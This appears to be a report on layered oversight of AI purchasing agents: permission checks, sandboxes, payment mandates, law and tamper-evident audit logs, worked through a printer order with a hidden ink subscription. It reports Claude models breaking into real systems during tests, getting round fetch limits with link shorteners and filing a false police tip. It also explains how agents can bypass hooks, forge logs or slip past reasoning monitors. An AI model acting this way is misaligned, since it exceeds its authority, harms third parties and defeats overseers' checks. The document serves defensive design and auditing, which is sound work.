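The dispute over the $180 arises only because nothing stopped the printer order. With the simplest version of each control, the order passes the permission check, the sandbox and the card issuer, and it probably binds the company too. None of the controls has malfunctioned, because each is designed to settle a different question.

| Control | Information it uses | When it acts | Answer for the printer order | What the answer leaves open |
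|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software permission check | The fields of the tool call and the company's written rules | Before the call runs | Allow if the rule tests only the $280 price, hold if it tests the $460 total | Whether the fields describe the real order, and whether the rule's author had the power to write it |
| Sandbox | The process, the files it opens and the address it contacts | While the program runs | Allow the connection to the shop | What the program orders there |
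| Payment approval | The card, the amount and the shop, plus any signed mandates | At checkout, and again for each monthly charge | Approve $280, then $15 a month | What the company bought and how much it will owe in total |
| Law | The instruction, the order, past dealings and what the shop knew | Usually after a dispute begins | In most of the United States, the order probably binds the company unless it has a defence such as mistake | Whether the company can recover its money, and from whom |

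A permission check or a sandbox can prevent a bad order but cannot withdraw one the shop has already received. A payment system can decline a charge and can sometimes reverse one later through a refund or chargeback. The law mostly decides afterwards who has to pay, though courts occasionally act in advance, as when Amazon briefly won an injunction against Perplexity. The prospect of liability may also make an agent's provider more careful, but it does not deter the software itself.

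This difference matters most when money cannot repair the harm. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access does not recall information somebody has already received. If the agent uploads the payroll file by mistake, a court may award damages, but the recipient still knows everyone's salary.

### Why no control fully replaces another

Each row below shows what could go wrong if the company relied on one control in place of another.

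| Control relied on | Instead of a permission check | Instead of a sandbox | Instead of payment approval | Instead of legal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | — | A script called "compare prices" also copies the payroll folder | A thief uses the company's card number at another shop | A manager who may spend only $100 writes a $300 limit into the policy |
| Sandbox | The order with ink goes to the same address as the order without it | — | The shop charges the stored card every month without using the company's computer | The shop has banned AI agents, but the connection still works |
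| Payment approval | The agent deletes the customer database, which involves no payment | A script sends the payroll file to a stranger, which involves no payment | — | The issuer declines an ink charge that the company may still owe |
| Law | Damages do not restore the deleted database | Damages do not make the payroll file secret again | A fraudulent seller disappears with the money before anyone can sue | — |

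The permission check and the AP2 mandate are the closest to being interchangeable, because both test written conditions before a purchase. If a company whose agent buys only from shops that accept mandates dropped its own check, it would depend on a shop that earns money from ink to refuse an order with unwanted ink.

The law applies whether or not the company plans for it, so it is a mistake to treat passing a software check as proof of legal authority. The insurer made this mistake when its system accepted a junior underwriter's approval for a property that needed a senior underwriter's.

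### What one control can take over from another

Partial replacement is common and often sensible. Suppose the agent only has to rank twenty printers from a spreadsheet. If it runs in a process with no network connection and no credentials, it can't pay for anything, so a payment check would add nothing. But if another program automatically orders the top-ranked printer, the company has to control that program.

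The company can also plan the task so that the agent needs fewer permissions. Zhou and Zhang recommend looking first for a plan that fits the permissions an agent already has, and asking for more only if there isn't one. Here the agent could fill the shopping basket and leave the manager to pay. The agent wouldn't need a card, but the manager would have to be available before the Friday deadline.

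A total limit of $300 on a card caps the loss on that card whatever the agent does, including things that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. But the limit does not cancel a debt, so the company might still owe any declined ink charges.

A contract can settle in advance who bears a risk. The company could agree with a regular supplier that no order commits it to more than $300 in total unless a named manager confirms the order in writing. The supplier would then bear the cost of unwanted ink even if the company's software failed completely. But the agreement would not bind any other shop, and a lawsuit over $180 would probably cost more than the ink.

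Sandboxes can replace many requests for human approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. This is safe only if the sandbox restricts both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access may be able to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

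Anthropic warns that a sandbox that allows network traffic can still leak any data the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted network paths.

The web version of Claude Code restricts one such path. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real credential for GitHub, a site that stores software projects. The proxy adds the credential to a request only after checking, for example, that the agent is changing the part of the project the user configured. A similar proxy for the shop could add the company's login only to orders of $300 or less.

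### When people approve almost everything

Human approval is a poor substitute for the other controls if the software asks for it too often. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

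Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so an engineer responsible for a live database might refuse more often.

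The study compared the testers with auto mode, a permission check in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Unlike the rule-based checks described earlier, it relies on a model's judgement. Anthropic has made it the default for most individual and team customers, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

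Users are much more critical of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional, substantial decision than to a stream of small ones. In the printer example, the manager shouldn't have to approve every search and page visit, and is more likely to carefully read a single request that shows the final order and its $460 total.

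### How the errors of two checks combine

Suppose one check misses 5% of bad orders and another misses 10%, and an order goes through only if both allow it. If their errors are independent, then:

both miss = 5% × 10% = 0.5%

If the two checks fail independently, 5 out of every 1,000 bad orders get past both. But checks that rely on the same false description tend to fail together. In the worst case, every bad order that gets past the better check also gets past the other, so 50 in 1,000 (5%) get past both.

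The printer order is close to this worst case if the agent reports a price of $280 and no monthly charge. The permission check uses those values, and the confirmation screen may show the manager the same ones unless it takes them from the order the shop signed.

Wrongful refusals add up. If the two checks wrongly refuse 2% and 3% of good orders, again independently, then:

wrongly refused = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94%

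Together, the two checks wrongly refuse about 5% of good orders, which can outweigh the benefit because good orders usually far outnumber bad ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 orders a month, 10 of them bad, and already uses the better check, which misses 5% of bad orders and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones. If the checks' errors are independent, adding the other check stops 0.45 more bad orders a month on average and wrongly refuses 29 more good ones. That is about 65 wrongful refusals for each bad order stopped, which might be worthwhile for heavy machinery but probably not for ink. If both checks miss the same bad orders, the second adds wrongful refusals but no protection.

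A designer can also reverse the trade-off by blocking an action only when two checks both flag it. Auto mode works this way. In Anthropic's tests, its quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second stage that could overturn those blocks cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

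The study with paid testers gives a rough measure of how far human and software errors overlap. The classifier, the model behind auto mode, missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers missed 910. If these errors were independent, the classifier and the testers would have missed about 100 of the same commands. The actual number, inferred from Anthropic's published counts, was 110, so the overlap was only slightly greater than chance. But the testers added little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

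Limiting what a check reads can make its errors more independent of the agent's. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect the classifier's decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier also can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the ID of a job it is trying to cancel.

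### Cybersecurity tests connected to the internet by mistake

A September 2026 Anthropic report includes a real example of overlapping errors. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard for such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products, so the company was relying mainly on isolation that was not in place.

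Anthropic later examined whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. A kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the incident that concerned the company most. The model had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

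In another incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the test network could reach it and it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model treated a network connection as legal permission, which only the company could have given.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is a good argument for fixing the sandbox first, but a company with no other working control is relying on a single network setting.

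### How restrictions get lost between controls

A limit can be lost between two controls even if both work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that lets the agent send email without restricting either. The mail service correctly accepts the credential, but it would also accept it for a message to Bob.

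The original limits therefore have to remain in force at every boundary the agent crosses. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow. The function α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. In words, the controls must not allow anything that the policy forbids. They may allow less than the policy permits, but this blocks some useful work.

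For the printer, P might permit one order of office equipment totaling at most $300. If M(P) is a login to the shop's website, it also allows the purchase of a $5,000 copier, so the condition fails. The company could ask the shop to enforce a $300 limit on that login, or it could block larger orders before they reach the shop.

To test the condition, the company needs an accurate account of what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts" that list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it, and what the tool may change in other systems. A contract for the ordering tool could state that an order may create later charges, so that the check requires the agent to report those charges. Somebody has to keep these contracts up to date, because a shop can introduce subscriptions without changing the name or format of its ordering tool.

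An agent can also exceed a limit by retrying a purchase. If a shop doesn't reply, the agent may change the order slightly or try another shop. A duplicate check that looks for identical requests, such as Fatmi's, won't recognise the new order as a repeat. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving the allowance for one printer before the agent's first attempt and tracking it until the shop reports the outcome. If the shop never reports one, the reservation may block a purchase the company still needs.

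### Several routes to the same result

The agent could order the printer by clicking through the shop's website, running a command or calling the shop's programming interface. A rule attached to one of these routes does not automatically cover the others. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in coding agents, where a limit enforced by one tool did not necessarily apply to the others.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a protocol for this problem:

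1. The company lists every route by which an agent can cause a protected effect, and makes all of them pass through a common checkpoint.
2. Software converts each request into a standard record with ten fields, including the operation, recipient, quantity and purpose.
3. If the policy allows the effect, the software issues a ticket for that request on that route.
4. Just before the action becomes permanent, the software converts the request again, compares it with the ticket, and checks that the target and the permission have not changed.
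5. The system that carries out the action returns a receipt. If no valid receipt arrives, the software treats the outcome as unknown and does not assume that the action failed.

A ticket is valid for only one route because the routes may have different defaults. For example, the shop's website might leave the ink plan unticked, while its programming interface adds the plan unless the request excludes it. An approval based on the website would then be wrong for an order placed through the programming interface, because that order could include the ink plan.

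Zhu and Wang built a simulated system with 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access, and five kinds of interface, for a total of 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through each of two versions of the connecting software, and every scenario ended as intended. They also calculated how many scenarios simpler sets of controls would handle correctly.

| Controls in place | Scenarios handled correctly | Share |
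|---|---|---|
| A check on the graphical interface only | 576 | 33.3% |
| One shared policy for all interfaces | 1,440 | 83.1% |
| The full protocol | 1,732 | 100% |

A check on one interface is even less effective than it looks from the 33.3% figure, because 480 of its 576 correct results are legitimate requests that would have gone through with no check. The other 96 are forbidden requests that arrived through the graphical interface.

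The shared policy fails in 292 scenarios. In 96 of them, the agent obtains a ticket for one route and uses it on another. In another 96, something changes between approval and action. In the remaining 100, the agent makes a forbidden disclosure by combining steps that are each allowed, such as reading a confidential document and sending a message to an outsider.

The perfect score shows that the software does what its designers specified on cases they wrote themselves, not how often real agents would get around a check. The percentages would also change with a different mix of scenarios. Zhu and Wang prove several security properties, but the proofs assume that the company's list of routes is complete. A company could easily forget, for example, that the agent can order a printer by emailing the shop's sales desk.

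### Approvals that no longer fit the action

An approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the manager approves the printer alone on Thursday afternoon. Overnight, the shop adds the ink plan to the same offer, and the agent places the order on Friday morning. The offer number and the $280 price still match what the manager saw.

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the ticket records the target's version, and the software refuses to continue if that version has changed. The protocol gave the expected result in all 168 further tests, which introduced problems such as changed facts, reused tickets and missing receipts.

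This protection depends on where the final check runs. Zhu and Wang place it next to the system that makes the change permanent, so nothing can change between the check and the action. For an outside purchase, that system belongs to the shop. The company can fetch the offer again just before ordering, but the shop could still change it between the fetch and the order. AP2 deals with this by having the agent sign a mandate for an order that the shop has already signed, so a changed order no longer matches what was signed.

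Withdrawing an approval may not stop the action either. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. If the manager changes their mind a minute after the agent places the order, the company needs the shop to cancel it. If the agent never received a reply, the company first has to find out whether the order exists.

Other approvals never covered the action. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed set of code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A check would make the same mistake if it treated the company's instruction to buy a printer as consent to buy a year of ink.

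### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal and less serious than the incidents in the September report. In some cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, another example of reaching a restricted result by a different route.

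In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions had ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

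Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on July 18 and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October. The police then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Payment approval was irrelevant because the tip cost nothing. The task required web access, so a network restriction would have helped only if somebody had thought to exclude police websites. A permission check that held every form submission for approval would have stopped the tip, but it would also have interrupted many harmless tasks. The law could assign responsibility only after somebody discovered the tip, which took more than two months.

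According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. An agent refused by one control may therefore try a route that the other controls do not cover. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

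## How is each layer specified, and how can it be audited?

The Philadelphia police could find out what had happened to the false tip because their website had kept a record of it. Anyone investigating the printer order would also need records, and the rules that applied when the agent placed it. Some of those rules are code that a computer can analyse completely, while others are written in ordinary language that reasonable people may interpret differently.

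### Who writes the rules

The table gives one rule from each layer as it might apply to the printer order. The contract term is invented, and the rows for card networks and statutes are paraphrases.

| Layer | Who writes the rule | A line for the printer order | Who can check compliance | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The company or its software vendor | `context.total_usd <= 300` | Anyone with the rules, the software and the request | A decision log |
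| Sandbox | Whoever runs the machine | `(deny file-read* (subpath "/Company/Payroll"))` | Anyone who can run tests on the machine | The settings, and blocked attempts if logging is on |
| Signed mandate | The agent drafts it and the manager approves it | `amount range: up to 30000 (US cents)` | The shop and the payment companies, each for its own part | Mandates and receipts |
| Card-network rules | Visa, Mastercard and other networks | A shop needs the cardholder's agreement before making recurring charges | The network and its member banks | Payment and dispute records |
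| Instruction | The office manager | "Buy a printer for at most $300 by Friday" | The manager or, in a dispute, a court | A message or chat |
| Contract | The company and the shop | "No order commits the buyer to more than $300 in total without written confirmation" | The parties or a court | The signed terms and later correspondence |
| Statute | A legislature | Software can form a contract that no person reviewed | Courts | The published law and court decisions |

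Two common languages for permission rules are Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, and Rego, which belongs to the open-source Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, the company's limit might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"place_order",
  resource
) when { context.total_usd <= 300 };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. It can answer only allow or deny, so other software has to turn a refused order into a request for the manager's approval. Rego rules can produce other answers, including a hold:

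```
hold if input.total_usd > 300
```

If the total is missing, Cedar can't evaluate the permit rule's condition, so it ignores the rule and refuses the order. In Rego, a missing total keeps the hold from taking effect, so the order may go ahead unless another rule requires a total. An auditor should therefore test rules with incomplete requests as well as expensive ones.

The sandbox line uses the format of Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, and stops a program from reading the payroll folder. Apple has not published a full specification of this format, so outsiders have to learn much of its behaviour by testing.

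Card networks set their rules through contracts with banks, which pass many of those rules on to shops. EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents and asked for comments. The framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

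### What can be proved and what can only be sampled

Testing a rule with a thousand orders leaves open what it would do with the next one. For a simple rule, a program called a solver can cover every possible order at once by searching for a counterexample. To find out whether the original printer rule ever allows more than $300 in total, it looks for an order that satisfies both of these conditions:

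price ≤ 300

price + monthly charge × months > 300

The printer order is one solution, with a price of $280 and a monthly charge of $15 for 12 months. If the rule tests the total, the solver finds no solution, which proves that the rule never allows a total above $300. The proof assumes that the total in the request is correct.

Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that would make this kind of analysis difficult. Rego is more flexible, so its users rely more on tests with chosen examples. Cedar's developers proved properties of a mathematical model of the language, then tested the actual software against the model by running both on many random inputs and comparing the results.

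Proof can also cover an operating system's kernel. The developers of seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, proved that its code follows its specification and later proved that it keeps programs apart as configured. The verification took about 20 person-years. The proofs hold only if the hardware works correctly, and they don't rule out leaks through the timing of operations. Linux has tens of millions of lines and no comparable proof, so confidence in the Linux sandboxes that Claude Code and Codex use has to come from testing and experience. Even on a verified kernel, a sandbox that allows connections to the shop would let the ink order through.

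Testing whether an agent can get around a check in a real company usually requires sampling. Fatmi made 10,000 direct calls to a tool, bypassing the permission check, and the tool rejected all of them. If these were a random sample of possible attempts, the true success rate would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence (3 ÷ 10,000). But the calls repeated one kind of attack on one test system, so they provide no evidence about routes that the test left out.

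Fatmi defines "coverage" as 1 minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 for normal operation. Taken literally, that figure means 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, so the measure may have counted attempts that the software rejected. An auditor would ask for the underlying records before accepting either reading.

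Deciding whether "buy a printer" covers an ink subscription requires interpreting the instruction, using evidence such as the company's past purchases and what the manager and the agent's provider had discussed. Neither proof nor sampling can settle this. But if a solver finds the order for $280 plus $15 a month before the agent starts work, the company can show it to the manager and ask whether the rule should allow it.

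### Three questions for an audit

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others:

- *Was the rule right?* Somebody has to judge whether the rule expressed what the company wanted, and whether its author was entitled to write it.
- *Was the rule enforced on every path?* Engineers have to find out whether the agent could place an order without passing the check.
- *Is the record true?* The auditor has to compare the log with evidence that the agent and its operator could not have changed.

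Even if the company enforced the original printer rule perfectly and kept an accurate log, the agent would still order the ink, because the rule allows it. A correct rule would not help either if the agent could reach the shop without being checked against it. Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that Cedar and Open Policy Agent can evaluate rules but do not themselves define how to intercept an action or issue a receipt for it. An auditor who reviews only the Cedar file has therefore not checked whether the rule is enforced.

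An auditor can find purchases missing from the agent's log by starting with the card statement and looking for a log entry to match each charge. Starting with the log would miss them. After a year, the statement shows one charge of $280 and twelve of $15 from the shop, but the log has a decision only for the $280 charge. The auditor can then ask who agreed to the other twelve.

A small sample can miss purchases that bypassed the check. If 1% did, a random sample of 60 would contain none of them about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The auditor would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors have little reason to sample card payments, because software can compare every charge with the log.

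### Could the agent have skipped the check?

*External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026) proposes a test for enforcement. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A single independent researcher wrote it, and it is not a standard. It was dated 16 May 2026 and set to expire on 17 November.

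The draft distinguishes evidence of a decision from a check that controls whether the action can happen. Suppose two companies each keep a signed log of the decision on every order. One company's software holds each order until permission arrives, while the other's logs the decision and sends the order regardless. As long as every decision is "allow", the two logs look the same.

B. distinguishes them with five questions about the "executor", the system that can carry out the action. The table applies these questions to two ways of controlling the printer order. In the first, the check is a hook in the agent's harness, and the agent can edit the rules and has the shop login. In the second, a separate proxy holds the login, and the agent can neither obtain the login nor change the proxy's settings.

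| Question | Answer needed | Hook in the harness | Separate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the order go ahead without permission from outside? | No | Yes, through a script that uses the login | No |
| Can the agent approve its own order, or bypass or rewrite the check? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the record of the decision exist before the order? | Yes | Yes, for orders that use the hook | Yes |
| Does a refusal, a timeout or missing evidence stop the order? | Yes | Depends on the settings | Yes, if the proxy sends nothing without an "allow" |
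| Is the final decision outside the agent's control? | Yes | No | Yes |

B. calls a control like the hook a "surrogate boundary", because it appears to control the action but the agent can bypass it. Such a control may still prevent mistakes. A human approval step is also a surrogate boundary if the agent can bypass it, however carefully the person reviews each request.

An auditor can test enforcement on a copy of the system by switching off the permission check and attempting a harmless order. If the order goes through, the system can execute orders without the check, so the signed log does not prove that the check was enforced.

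The test's central requirement is that permission come from outside the executor's "trust domain", but the draft does not define that term, so it is unclear whether a proxy counts as outside if the same administrator runs both it and the agent. The five questions also omit one of the draft's requirements, that the decision apply to the exact action that follows. A proxy could approve a $280 printer, send the shop an order worth $460, and still satisfy all five.

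Another individual's draft, *Action Evidence Boundary* (2026), focuses on that last step. The system that makes the change would first determine exactly what it is about to do, then compare that action with the credential, delegation, permit and human approval it has received. None of these is enough alone. In the printer example, that system belongs to the shop, so the company would need the shop's cooperation.

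### Why a log the agent can write is weak evidence

In a conventional operating system, a program under audit cannot change the audit trail. Li and colleagues found that coding agents write their own logs, and found no ready-made solution to this problem in operating-system design. An agent that misunderstood its task may record the misunderstanding as fact, and an agent under an attacker's control may leave the attack out of its log.

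A false entry can also affect what the agent does next. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested do not verify saved sessions, and they loaded a forged record as a message from the user. Someone able to change the file could add "yes, include the ink", and both the agent and a later investigator might mistake it for the manager's approval.

Linking the entries makes changes easier to detect. Each entry gets a digest that depends on its own contents and on the digest before it:

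dᵢ = H(entryᵢ, dᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function, as in AP2. If someone changes entry 17, its digest changes and no longer matches the one used for entry 18. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every later digest. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest digest to someone outside the agent's control, such as the company's auditor, because a forger would then have to change that copy as well.

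An unaltered chain can still be incomplete or contain false entries, because it holds only what somebody recorded. If the agent reported a price of $280 and no monthly charge, the chain preserves that report unchanged. Errico proposes receipts that cover the outcome as well as the action, its context and the decision. A receipt with the shop's confirmation attached could reveal the difference between $280 and $460 if the confirmation states the monthly charge.

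The log must also show who acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, warns that an agent using a person's credentials cannot be told apart from that person in every audit log. If the agent orders with the manager's login, the shop's records show the manager's name. The company then has to rely on its own records to show that the agent placed the order.

### Official requirements on logging and identity

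The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations using these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly.

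An agent that buys office printers is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, describes high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. A company could still use the Act's logging rules as a model for its purchasing agent, but keeping logs for six months would be too short for ink that is billed monthly, because the log of the order might be deleted before the shop made the last charge.

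The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for agents' identities and permissions. Its February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how agents can keep tamper-proof logs and how to trace an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. It suggests building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own cryptographic identities.

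The planned project covers agents inside organisations and initially excludes those from untrusted outside sources. It could help the company manage its purchasing agent, but it would not help the shop identify whose agent was visiting. Its main product would be a non-binding practice guide with worked examples. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a November talk, says the paper received more than 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned".

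NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system operating it. It also warns that when people habitually approve everything, an approval is weaker evidence that they accepted the action. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

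NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its voluntary practices include securing the systems that monitor agents and keeping evidence after an incident. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An ink order prompted by a seller's planted text would not meet this definition, because an adversary instructed the agent.

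Card networks and banks require by contract that organisations that store, process or transmit card data follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Under the standard, these organisations must limit access to that data, identify each user, log access, protect the logs from alteration and keep them for at least a year. These requirements may apply to the agent's software if it handles the company's card number. Using a payment service that keeps the number away from the agent would leave much less to audit.

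The council responsible for the standard has also issued a supplement on AI systems in payment environments, which Malone announced on the council's blog in *Just Published*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* that the council calls for human approval of agents' actions involving cardholder data. The standard protects card data but does not assess purchases, so a company could meet all the card-data requirements and still buy unwanted ink.

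### Reconstructing the printer order

No single organisation is likely to have all the evidence about the printer order. Assuming the agent paid by card with AP2 mandates, an auditor would ask for the following.

| Evidence | Who probably holds it | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's instruction and later messages | The company and the agent's provider | Whether anyone mentioned ink or a total cost |
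| The manager's spending limit | The company's finance department | Whether the manager could authorise the purchase |
| The policy in force, its author and its change history | The company or its software vendor | Which rule applied and who approved it |
| The tool call and the signed decision | The operator of the permission check | Which price and charges the check used |
| Sandbox settings and connection logs | The operator of the machine | Which routes to the shop were open |
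| The product page and checkout page as the agent received them | The shop, and perhaps the agent's provider | Whether the shop disclosed the $15 monthly charge |
| The signed order and Checkout Mandates | The shop and the agent's provider | What the agent accepted and what the manager had approved |
| Payment Mandates | The credential provider and other payment companies | The approved amount and payee |
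| The $280 charge and the monthly charges | The card issuer, the shop's bank and the company | What the company paid and when |
| Delivery records, invoices and complaints | The shop, the delivery firm and the company | Whether the company kept the ink after learning of the subscription |

The auditor would sort these records by time and match them by order number, amount and digest. If the shop's signed order lists $280 plus $15 a month but the tool call contains only $280, the monthly charge disappeared between the shop's offer and the company's check, and the agent's copy of the checkout page may show where. If the tool call contains both charges and the policy allowed them, the auditor should look at who wrote the rule and what the manager asked for.

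Getting the records may be harder than interpreting them. The company controls its own policy and card statements, but it may need a contractual right to obtain the provider's logs and a lawsuit to obtain the shop's. Product pages also change, sometimes within hours. To avoid relying on the shop for a record of what the page showed, the company can have ordinary software save the full checkout page to a folder the agent cannot change, just before the agent places an order.
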